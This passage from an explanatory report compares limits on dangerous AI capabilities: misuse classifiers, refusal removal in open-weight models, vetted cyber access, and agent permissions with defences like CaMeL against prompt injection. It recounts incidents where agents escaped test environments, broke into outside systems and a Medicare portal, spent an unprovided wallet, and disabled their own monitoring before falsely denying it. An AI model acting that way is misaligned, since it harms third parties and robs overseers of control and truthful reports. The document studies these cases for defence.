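where *c₁* is the cost of the small classifier, *c₂* the cost of the large one and *q* the share of exchanges that go on to it. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. If the large one costs 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of using it for everything. The small classifier can also afford to raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal.

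The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that works on the model's own activations. The model has to compute these anyway to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\bar{z}_t}}, \qquad \bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{t-k} + b\right)$$

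Here **a** is the list of activations at one token, and training on labelled conversations sets **w** and *b*. The probe gives each token a score, and the researchers train it on the average of the last *M* scores.

Suppose four tokens in a row score −3, −2, 5 and −4. The third token alone would give a probability of 99 percent, but the average score of −1 gives 27 percent. Averaging prevents a harmless answer from being flagged because of one high-scoring token.

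Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than a text classifier, because an attacker can choose the words of a request but has much less control over the activations they produce. Each also catches some things the other misses, so the system uses both for its final decision.

In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final version of the filter flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, and Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 percent. Even so, most of the people it blocks are probably innocent. A provider might handle 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous. A filter that stops 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the rest will block about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than 2 percent of its blocks will be correct. The mistakes will fall mainly on chemists and biologists, because they ask most of the harmless questions that resemble the forbidden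 ones.

### Refusals in downloaded models

These filters run on the provider's computers, so they protect only hosted models. A developer can publish a filter with an open-weight model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that malicious users can remove it.

Researchers have known for some time that refusals are weak once an attacker has the weights. Mushtaq and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and others, which found that a model's refusals on many subjects can depend on a single direction in its activations. In 2023, Lermen and others undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 in computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

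Defences against hostile retraining, such as TAR, are designed for an attacker who has to teach the model something harmful. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) pointed out that a pretrained model already has a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to get it to answer. They tried two simple, well-known attacks that involve no further training. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model and the test.

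A model that complies may still give wrong instructions, so a 96 percent success rate doesn't mean that 96 percent of the answers would work. But the result undermines the earlier tests of these defences, which mostly covered retraining. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes another line of work on safety limits that developers could verify mathematically, but nobody has demonstrated such limits on a model as large as those leading companies use.

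Removing refusals in one subject can also weaken them in others. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed Mistral's refusals on computer security, its refusal rate for other unsafe requests fell from 94 to 64 percent, while Qwen's fell only from 98 to 91 percent. Removing refusals on general safety did more damage, cutting Mistral's refusal rate from 67 to 10 percent on computer security and from 96.5 to 39.5 percent on biased requests. General knowledge hardly changed. Extra training restored many of the lost refusals, but not all.

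A company that wants to give security experts a more helpful model could retrain a copy to refuse less, but the copy might also become more willing to help with unrelated harms. It is safer to loosen the filter around the unchanged model for those users.

Open-weight models can make hosted ones less safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, which providers monitor much more closely.

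### Finding a flaw to fix it or to exploit it

Computer security is an especially hard subject to restrict because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. To make a program safer, a defender has to read the code, find a flaw and often trigger it to confirm that it's real. An attacker does all of this too, and their work differs mainly at the end, when the defender writes a repair and the attacker breaks into somebody's system. Removing the skill from a model would therefore leave defenders without its help.

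In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just released Opus 4.7*, only cyber defenders and critical infrastructure partners could use it. Anthropic restricted access because of the risk that such models pose to computer security. It said it would first test new safeguards on less capable models and work towards a broad release later.

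A week later it released the first of those models, Claude Opus 4.7. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while leaving its other abilities intact. The announcement didn't explain how Anthropic had done this or whether it had worked. Opus 4.7 was less skilled at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable overall, so the difference is weak evidence that the effort worked.

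Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities but didn't rely on the reduction. It released the model with filters that block high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply for fuller access. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic had intentionally weakened the model as a digital weapon, which assumes the experiment succeeded.

### One model under two names

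The stronger models that followed kept their cyber capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply and pass a check. Any difference in what the two will do for a hacker therefore comes from the filters and the terms of access.

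For example, Fable 5, an earlier version from June 2026, used classifiers to detect risky cyber requests and send them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. So Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cyber tests, according to Anthropic's system card. A user who didn't bypass the filter would have found it hard to tell its effect from a real lack of skill. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

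The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful cyber requests in an outside company's test, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but the test used single requests, and attackers can hold long conversations and keep their best methods secret.

The drawback was a large number of interruptions. Anthropic admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Fewer than 5 percent of sessions switched to the older model. The Hacker News explains that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower.

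An average like this can hide a heavy burden on a small group. If security professionals accounted for 4 percent of sessions and the filter interrupted all of those sessions, the total could still be under 5 percent. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine defensive work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. His experience suggests that the concern is real, though he was describing his first tests, which may not represent the whole profession.

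The 5 percent is also far above the 0.05 percent that Anthropic had measured on Sonnet 4.5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects. But the gap suggests that Sonnet 4.5's rate was so low partly because its filters had a narrow target. It's easier to pick out requests about making chemical weapons than to separate hostile hacking from ordinary security work.

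Anthropic reported in a system card that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, though its filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The company chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks, and said it would keep blocking some harmless uses.

Without the filter, most users would probably have had no access to Fable, since Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public until it had better safeguards. A user whom the filter sends to Opus 4.8 in one session out of twenty can still use the stronger model in the other nineteen. But that access is of little help to a defender who needs Fable for exactly the work that the filter blocks.

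### Checking the user instead of the request

A filter has to judge a request mostly from its text, and a defender and an attacker can send the same text. For example, Anthropic lets all users search for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the code itself doesn't prove who owns it. Vetted access adds information about the person asking.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three levels as of October 2026:

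- **Defense Access** is open to organisations and to individuals with a paid plan.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations only. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find the weaknesses before somebody else does.
- **Specialized Access** is also for organisations only, and Anthropic reviews each one in depth together with the US government.

Applicants describe their security work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Approved users get models with looser filters, which helps with tasks such as analysing malware or checking whether someone could exploit a flaw. The ordinary usage policy still applies, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

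The programme's security rules are strict because a stolen account would give the thief the same access. Members at the Defense level must adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a model, by 15 December 2026. Until then, each key expires after seven days.

Anthropic also limits how far members can pass the capability on. Members may use the model on their own code and systems. A firm needs separate approval for its staff to do security work for customers with the model, and the customers may receive only finished results, such as a report or repaired code. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from firms that wanted to build the model into a product.

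The programme normally requires Anthropic to keep records of members' use so that it can detect abuse after approval, and people review the cases that software flags. However, organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can join without these records. Anthropic presumably trusts them more, but it would have less evidence if one of their employees misused the model.

Vetting excludes some legitimate users. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, although many of them look for flaws in other people's software for a living. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where a government could force a member to hand over its access. Looser vetting would help more defenders but also make it easier for an attacker to pose as one.

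OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, which gave security professionals fuller access after they verified their identity.

### A test with the safeguards off

The damage a failed filter could do depends on the capability behind it. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this for three OpenAI models and published the results in December 2026. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any way in, so a model had to find its own route.

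Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

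The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do without them. A member of the public who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would first have to get past its refusals and filters. Thesis9 adds that the network had no security team watching it and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A well-defended company might therefore be harder to break into.

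The test still helps in judging the restrictions because, in the terms of the test for comparing limits, it measures dangerous performance before anyone adds a limit. That performance is now so high that even rare filter failures can lead to a lot of harm, since an attacker who gets through once may need only $50 and an afternoon. Constantin writes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice is sensible however well OpenAI's filters work, because models without such filters may later have similar skills.

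### Biological misuse in practice

Tests with paid attackers can't show who misuses a model in ordinary life. Anthropic has published several reports on such misuse. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes the September 2026 report, which covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026 involving spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and people whose research could have led to biological weapons.

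In one case, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project aimed to alter the virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

It is hard to say how much harm this prevented, because the request was for help with a funding application, which a scientist able to do such work could probably write unaided. Anthropic acknowledged that the research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments, though it could also make the virus more dangerous. If the applicant was an honest scientist, the block was a false refusal, but it was impossible to tell from the text of the application. Anthropic has since set up a verification programme for the life sciences as well.

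The report also says the restrictions have become broader because the models have become more capable. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were far too weak to help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, so their safeguards mainly kept novices from learning how to recreate known weapons. The company can no longer be sure that its newest models are too weak to help skilled people, so Fable 5 restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions. When a developer leaves the capability in, each improvement in the model can therefore lead it to restrict more subjects for ordinary users, including questions that an older model would have answered.

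Only one case in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. In that case, someone ran a large, secret campaign to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Filters on dangerous questions only partly protect against such copying, because a copier can learn a great deal from harmless answers. If the copy acquires a dangerous skill, its owner can use that skill without Anthropic's restrictions.

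This kind of report can't give a success rate, because it includes only the misuse that the company noticed and would miss a filter's worst failures. Fable and Mythos appear in almost none of the cases, which is a good sign, but those models were also newer, so people had less time to misuse them and Anthropic had less time to find out.

### When the filter isn't ready

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He said Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause would last until the classifiers improved, and it had already delayed some launches.

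Johnson's article partly confuses the release pause with a separate decision to delay pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay doesn't affect models already on sale. Only the release pause concerns filters, and Amodei set no date for its end.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. On this view, a company that keeps a dangerous capability and relies on a filter has to pause the entire model, including its harmless uses, if the filter is weak.

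The pause also applies only to the general public. Employees can use a model before its release, and filters built for customers may not be enough for them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had separately delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

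## Agents with limited permissions

The OpenAI models in the Zero Energy test could break into a company network only because they had a connection to it. A developer can restrict a model's tools and permissions instead of removing or filtering its skills. For example, an agent might have no network connection, no passwords, read-only access to files, or a budget of $50.

Limiting an agent's permissions suits computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skill. A model can look for flaws in one company's code without being able to reach anyone else's. But somebody has to choose the permissions for each job, and useful jobs often need several at once.

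### Forbidding email or withholding the account

The owner of an AI assistant can stop it from sending email by instructing it not to or by giving it no email account. The instruction is a behavioural restriction. It fails if the assistant misreads it, if someone talks the assistant out of it, or if the assistant treats finishing the job as more important. Withholding the account is an enforced limit, because the assistant then has no way to send an email, though it can still write one.

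Computer scientists have long preferred enforced limits. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires. For example, a program that prints documents doesn't need permission to delete them. Without that permission, it can't delete them even if it has a fault or an attacker takes it over.

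A single limit often blocks less than its name suggests:

| Limit | What it blocks | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection | Sending data out, attacking other systems | Damage files on its own machine |
| No passwords or keys | Logging in as its owner | Use anything that needs no login |
| Read-only files | Changing or deleting the files | Copy their contents into a message |
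| Cap of $50 per payment | One large payment | Make a hundred payments of $50 |

### An email assistant with three permissions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of an assistant that reads new email, searches old email and sends replies. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the assistant reads, and it follows them as if they came from its owner. For instance, a spam message could tell the assistant to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models.

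This leak depends on three permissions. The assistant has to read text from strangers, see private data, and send messages. Withdrawing any one of them stops the leak, but each choice rules out different tasks:

| Permission withdrawn | Where the attack stops | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | The hostile message never reaches the assistant | Summarising all new mail, answering a new customer |
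| Seeing private data | The assistant has nothing private to send | Searching old mail, replying in light of earlier messages |
| Sending messages | The assistant can't pass on what it collects | Replying and forwarding without the owner's help |

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, at least until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The third property is the ability to change outside systems in any way or to send messages. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions.

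A filter for hostile messages would keep all the tasks, but an attacker can try again and again. If the filter catches 99 percent of hostile messages and an attacker sends 500, each with an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

An assistant that can't send anything out is safe from all 500. But opening a web page can also send information out, because the address can contain data. Meta's design for a travel assistant therefore prevents the assistant from visiting addresses it composed itself.

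Meta also suggests partial versions of each limit, which let the assistant do more of its tasks. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or send drafts only after the owner approves them. These partial limits are weaker than withdrawing the permission, because a trusted friend can forward a hostile message and, as Meta acknowledges, people may give approval without reading the warning.

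An agent's permissions can also change partway through a job. The agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's files. A hostile web page could still mislead it, but the agent would have no way to send the files to the attacker.

### CaMeL makes the plan before reading the mail

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three permissions but controls how it combines them. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in four steps:

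1. A planning model reads the owner's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program containing every step of the job.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text when the program needs something from it, such as a date in an email. This model has no tools.
3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each piece of data came from and what the agent may do with it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these records against a security policy and blocks any use that the policy forbids.

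If the owner asks for a summary of today's messages to go to Julie, the program fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. A hostile message could make the summary wrong, but it couldn't add another recipient, because the planning model has already finished writing the program.

The policy deals with private data that would otherwise go to the wrong person. In outline, if a value *v* draws on the values *v₁* to *vₙ*, the people who may receive it are

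$$R(v) = R(v_1) \cap R(v_2) \cap \dots \cap R(v_n)$$

where *R* is the set of people allowed to see a value and ∩ keeps only those who appear in every set. If Julie and Tom may see one message but only Tom may see another, the agent can send a summary of both to Tom but not to Julie.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo.

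CaMeL is less suited to requests such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks", because the planning model can't read the email and can only prepare for requests it predicts. These open-ended tasks are also the most dangerous for other agents. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the text determine what the agent should do. They add that people typically leave some details to the agent.

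Their main experiment tested ten defences with attacks that a language model kept rewriting when they failed. One filter had stopped every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed attacks often make defences look better than they are, and that most defences either remain insecure or make the agent much less useful. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions did hold up. CaMeL's approach has an advantage because it doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop it.

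### Later versions of CaMeL

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a program with branches for what might appear there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that developers can check an agent's behaviour against rules before it runs.

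Command lines have proved harder to protect. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL that checked an agent's commands, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it. Progent, another system that restricts permissions, reduced the agents' useful work by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. The paper cautions that these results apply to its own adaptations and not to every version of CaMeL or Progent. A command line may be especially difficult to protect because it is a single tool that can do almost anything the computer can.

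Several agents working together can also create a leak that none of them would allow alone. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies on data. A coordinating agent had to send Julie a summary of job applicants. It got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent, which could send messages.

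The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

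The two agents at either end would each have passed Meta's test individually, but together they had all three properties. The database agent handled private data and untrusted text but couldn't send messages, while the notification agent could send messages but had no access to the database.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the new version. Most of the benefit therefore came from protecting each agent separately, but the demonstration shows why a determined attacker might still succeed. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new version, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

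### Test environments that were open to the internet

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many cases in which agents had gone beyond what people intended. Most of the best-documented cases happened in training or testing, where the companies left off some of the safeguards they use for customers. These cases are poor evidence of how often a public product misbehaves, but they show how limits on permissions can fail.

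Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left internet access open. Claude models reached real systems and broke into those of three organisations.

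Anthropic found the problem in 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A later Anthropic review counted four incidents. A failure this rare is easy to miss in a small trial but likely to occur when a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

The three models in the original report reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic notes that newer models may be better at stopping, but three uncontrolled cases can't establish that.

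Telling a model "You do not have internet access" describes its environment but doesn't forbid anything. If the description is wrong, a model that reaches the internet may conclude that the websites it finds are part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

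OpenAI had a similar problem in Irregular's tests, where one of its models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. In a separate evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute identified 19 events outside the intended limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, which included opening accounts with outside companies, and another developer's models were responsible for the rest. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, three days after the evaluation began.

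### OpenAI's agents get out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's most serious case. OpenAI had turned off internet access and communication between agents in many of its training and test environments. But the agents could still install software through an internal service that had its own internet connection, and they found ways to use that service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

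In July the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for answers to a difficult set of security exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages. A persistent agent has many more opportunities to test the limits set on it when its task is impossible, so Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved.

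OpenAI staff had noticed some of the messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In another test after the incident, the software and instructions used in ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. Behavioural restrictions can therefore greatly reduce how often agents test an enforced limit, but they can't replace the limit.

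### Money, data and monitoring

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that the company often discovered them months later. In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment to finish its task. A spending cap on the testers' account wouldn't have prevented this, because the money wasn't in that account.

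Another agent was researching medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one government body and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't notify the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said at that stage no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

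An agent that researches public information could easily satisfy Meta's rule, because it doesn't need its owner's private data. But the rule is meant to protect the owner from prompt injection, not other people from the agent. Meta says agents also need other safeguards, including least privilege.

OpenAI responded to the incidents by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, according to Forlini, and by extending its monitoring. But monitoring works only if agents can't turn it off. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Clearer instructions would help, but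 removing agents' ability to change the monitoring would be more reliable, because they then couldn't weaken it for any reason.

### How skill makes up for a missing tool

Withholding an email account doesn't always keep an agent from getting one. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude needed an email address to register with a public software library. Nobody had given it one, but it had internet access. After several failed attempts, it found a free email provider and opened an account.

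An administrator therefore needs to consider what an agent could do with its permissions, as well as the permissions themselves. Let *P* be the set of actions that the agent's tools and accounts directly allow, and *D* the set of actions that the administrator wants to prevent. A simple check is that they have nothing in common:

$$P \cap D = \varnothing$$

But an agent with skill *s* may be able to use *P* to reach a larger set of actions, *Rₛ(P)*. The limit holds only if

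$$R_s(P) \cap D = \varnothing$$

In that incident, Claude's permissions *P* included using the internet but not sending email. Opening an email account was in *Rₛ(P)* because Claude was skilled enough to find a provider and register. A less capable model with the same permissions might have given up. The same permissions may therefore be safe for an older model but unsafe for a newer one.

The same calculation has to include any service that the agent can control. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but the software service did, so the agents could reach the internet through it. Agents that share information can also combine their permissions:

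$$R_s(P_1 \cup P_2) \supseteq R_s(P_1) \cup R_s(P_2)$$

*P₁* and *P₂* are the sets of permissions held by two agents, and ∪ combines them. The left side can be larger than the right, as it was with the database and notification agents. Checking each agent separately would miss the difference.

Even a harmless-looking website can connect agents that their developer meant to keep apart. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on an old German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Giving an agent web access for reading may also allow it to post.

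The two companies have changed their test environments with such combinations in mind. OpenAI has built network controls so that breaking into one service doesn't by itself give an agent access to the internet. Anthropic asks outside testers to block every connection by default except the one to the model, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the test environment. Before an evaluation, the testers should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision and without internet access. This estimates *Rₛ(P)* directly, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

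### Why customers want fewer limits

Cutting off the internet is practical for a test, but it would make many commercial agents useless. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for customers on more expensive plans, then opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

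A Dot with access to the web and a user's mailbox can have all three properties in Meta's rule. Under that rule, it shouldn't act without supervision. But people buy such an agent partly to avoid supervising the work, and frequent requests for approval make it less useful. Meta, which now offers a competing agent called Muse, acknowledged in 2025 that some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, would be hard to fit into its rule.

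Each new account is useful partly because the agent can combine it with the others. With *n* accounts, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five accounts to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Most pairs may be harmless, but somebody has to check them, and some leaks need three or more permissions, so checking pairs won't find them.

One solution is to grant permissions for a single task and withdraw them afterwards. An agent booking a restaurant, for example, may need the user's calendar and a small budget, but not the mailbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent has permission to take, so security teams at businesses have to check that its tasks stay within bounds. A person with a $20 subscription has no security team, and will probably find it easier to connect every account once than to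 choose permissions for each task.

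## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven limits are applied in very different places, so undoing them requires different things, such as a password, a court ruling or a folder of documents.

| Case | Where the limit sits | Who can undo it, and the cost | Useful ability lost | Exceptions | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck speed limiter | Setting in the engine computer | The owner, in minutes, with a password and about $1,100 of equipment | Passing and accelerating above the set speed | Only by changing the setting beforehand | Plug-in reader, speed gun |
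| Legal duty to use a truck limiter | Statute or regulation | A court or government; the US dropped its plan in 2025 | Some freight per hour, extra speed in an emergency | None at the wheel in Ontario | Roadside checks and fines |
| Speed assistance in cars | Software with a map or camera | EU drivers, with a switch; Virginia offenders risk jail | Speed for overtaking, or when the map is wrong | From a free override to 30 seconds at 5 mph over | Approval tests, fleet records |
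| Unlearning | Edited weights | Anyone with the weights; ten examples undid one method | Neighbouring subjects, such as basic virology | Only with a second, unedited model | Quizzes and relearning attacks |
| Data filtering | Training data | Anyone with the weights, the missing material and $50 to $80 of computing | Some harmless knowledge of the same subject | A document in the prompt, or a second model | Quizzes and relearning attacks |
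| Refusals and filters | Weights and the provider's servers | Skilled attackers, after many hours; almost anyone if the weights are public | Answers to harmless questions that look dangerous | Vetted access | Paid attackers, usage records |
| Agent permissions | Tools, accounts and networks | The account holder at once; sometimes the agent, by another route | Tasks that need the missing permission | Task by task | Escape tests, monitoring |

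When the capability remains, somebody can usually allow an exception for a good reason, though with a truck limiter they have to do so in advance. Unlearning and data filtering rule out most exceptions within a single model, and in return they should be much harder to undo. Filtering is harder to undo, up to a point, but unlearning mostly hasn't been.

### Four conditions for removal

A removal has to leave useful performance nearly intact and keep dangerous performance low even after an attack. It can do both only if four things are true:

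- Developers can separate the dangerous range from the useful one.
- They can measure the danger that remains.
- The person who wants the capability back can't restore it cheaply.
- Few legitimate users need it.

Speed looks easy to separate, since everything above 105 km/h lies on one side of a line. But a truck maker can only remove the higher speeds by removing engine power, and a truck needs that power at low speeds too. At a steady speed *v*, the engine has to deliver roughly

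$$P = v\,(c\,m g + s\,m g + k v^2)$$

where *m* is the truck's mass, *g* the strength of gravity and *s* the slope of the road, while *c* and *k* describe the resistance of the tires and the air. Take a truck of 36 tonnes with *c* = 0.006 and *k* = 3.6 in metric units. It needs about 150 kilowatts to hold 105 km/h on the flat. With an engine of exactly that size, it would climb a 4 percent slope at about 33 km/h. Power is dual-use, which is a good reason to fit a governor to a strong engine instead of building a weak one.

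Biology has a similar problem. Only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical articles covers dangerous topics such as engineering a pandemic virus, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. But inside a model, the dangerous questions lie close to ordinary ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model's activations on hazardous biology questions and on ordinary virology exam questions. About 43 percent of the ordinary questions fell inside the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous ones. The comparison reduced thousands of dimensions to two, which can make groups look closer than they are, and virology is about the closest harmless subject to the hazardous questions. Even so, a developer who removes what lies inside that region will probably lose some ordinary virology.

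Barez and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, which is that models may rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge. Facts can be fairly localised, but a capability comes from combining many facts and skills. They expect a single training document to be the easiest target for removal, followed by knowledge spread over many documents, then knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and finally abilities that arise from combining facts and skills.

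A rough calculation shows why this matters more as models improve. Suppose a dangerous procedure has *k* steps, and the model can work out each missing step from what it still knows with probability *q*. If the steps are independent, it rebuilds the whole procedure with probability

$$q^k$$

With five steps, that is about 3 percent if *q* = 0.5 and 59 percent if *q* = 0.9. A removal that works on today's model could therefore fail on a model that reasons better, even if it is trained on the same filtered data.

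Barez and colleagues argue this point without testing it. The protein models offer some indirect evidence, since extra training on non-viral proteins restored part of the largest filtered model's ability with viral ones.

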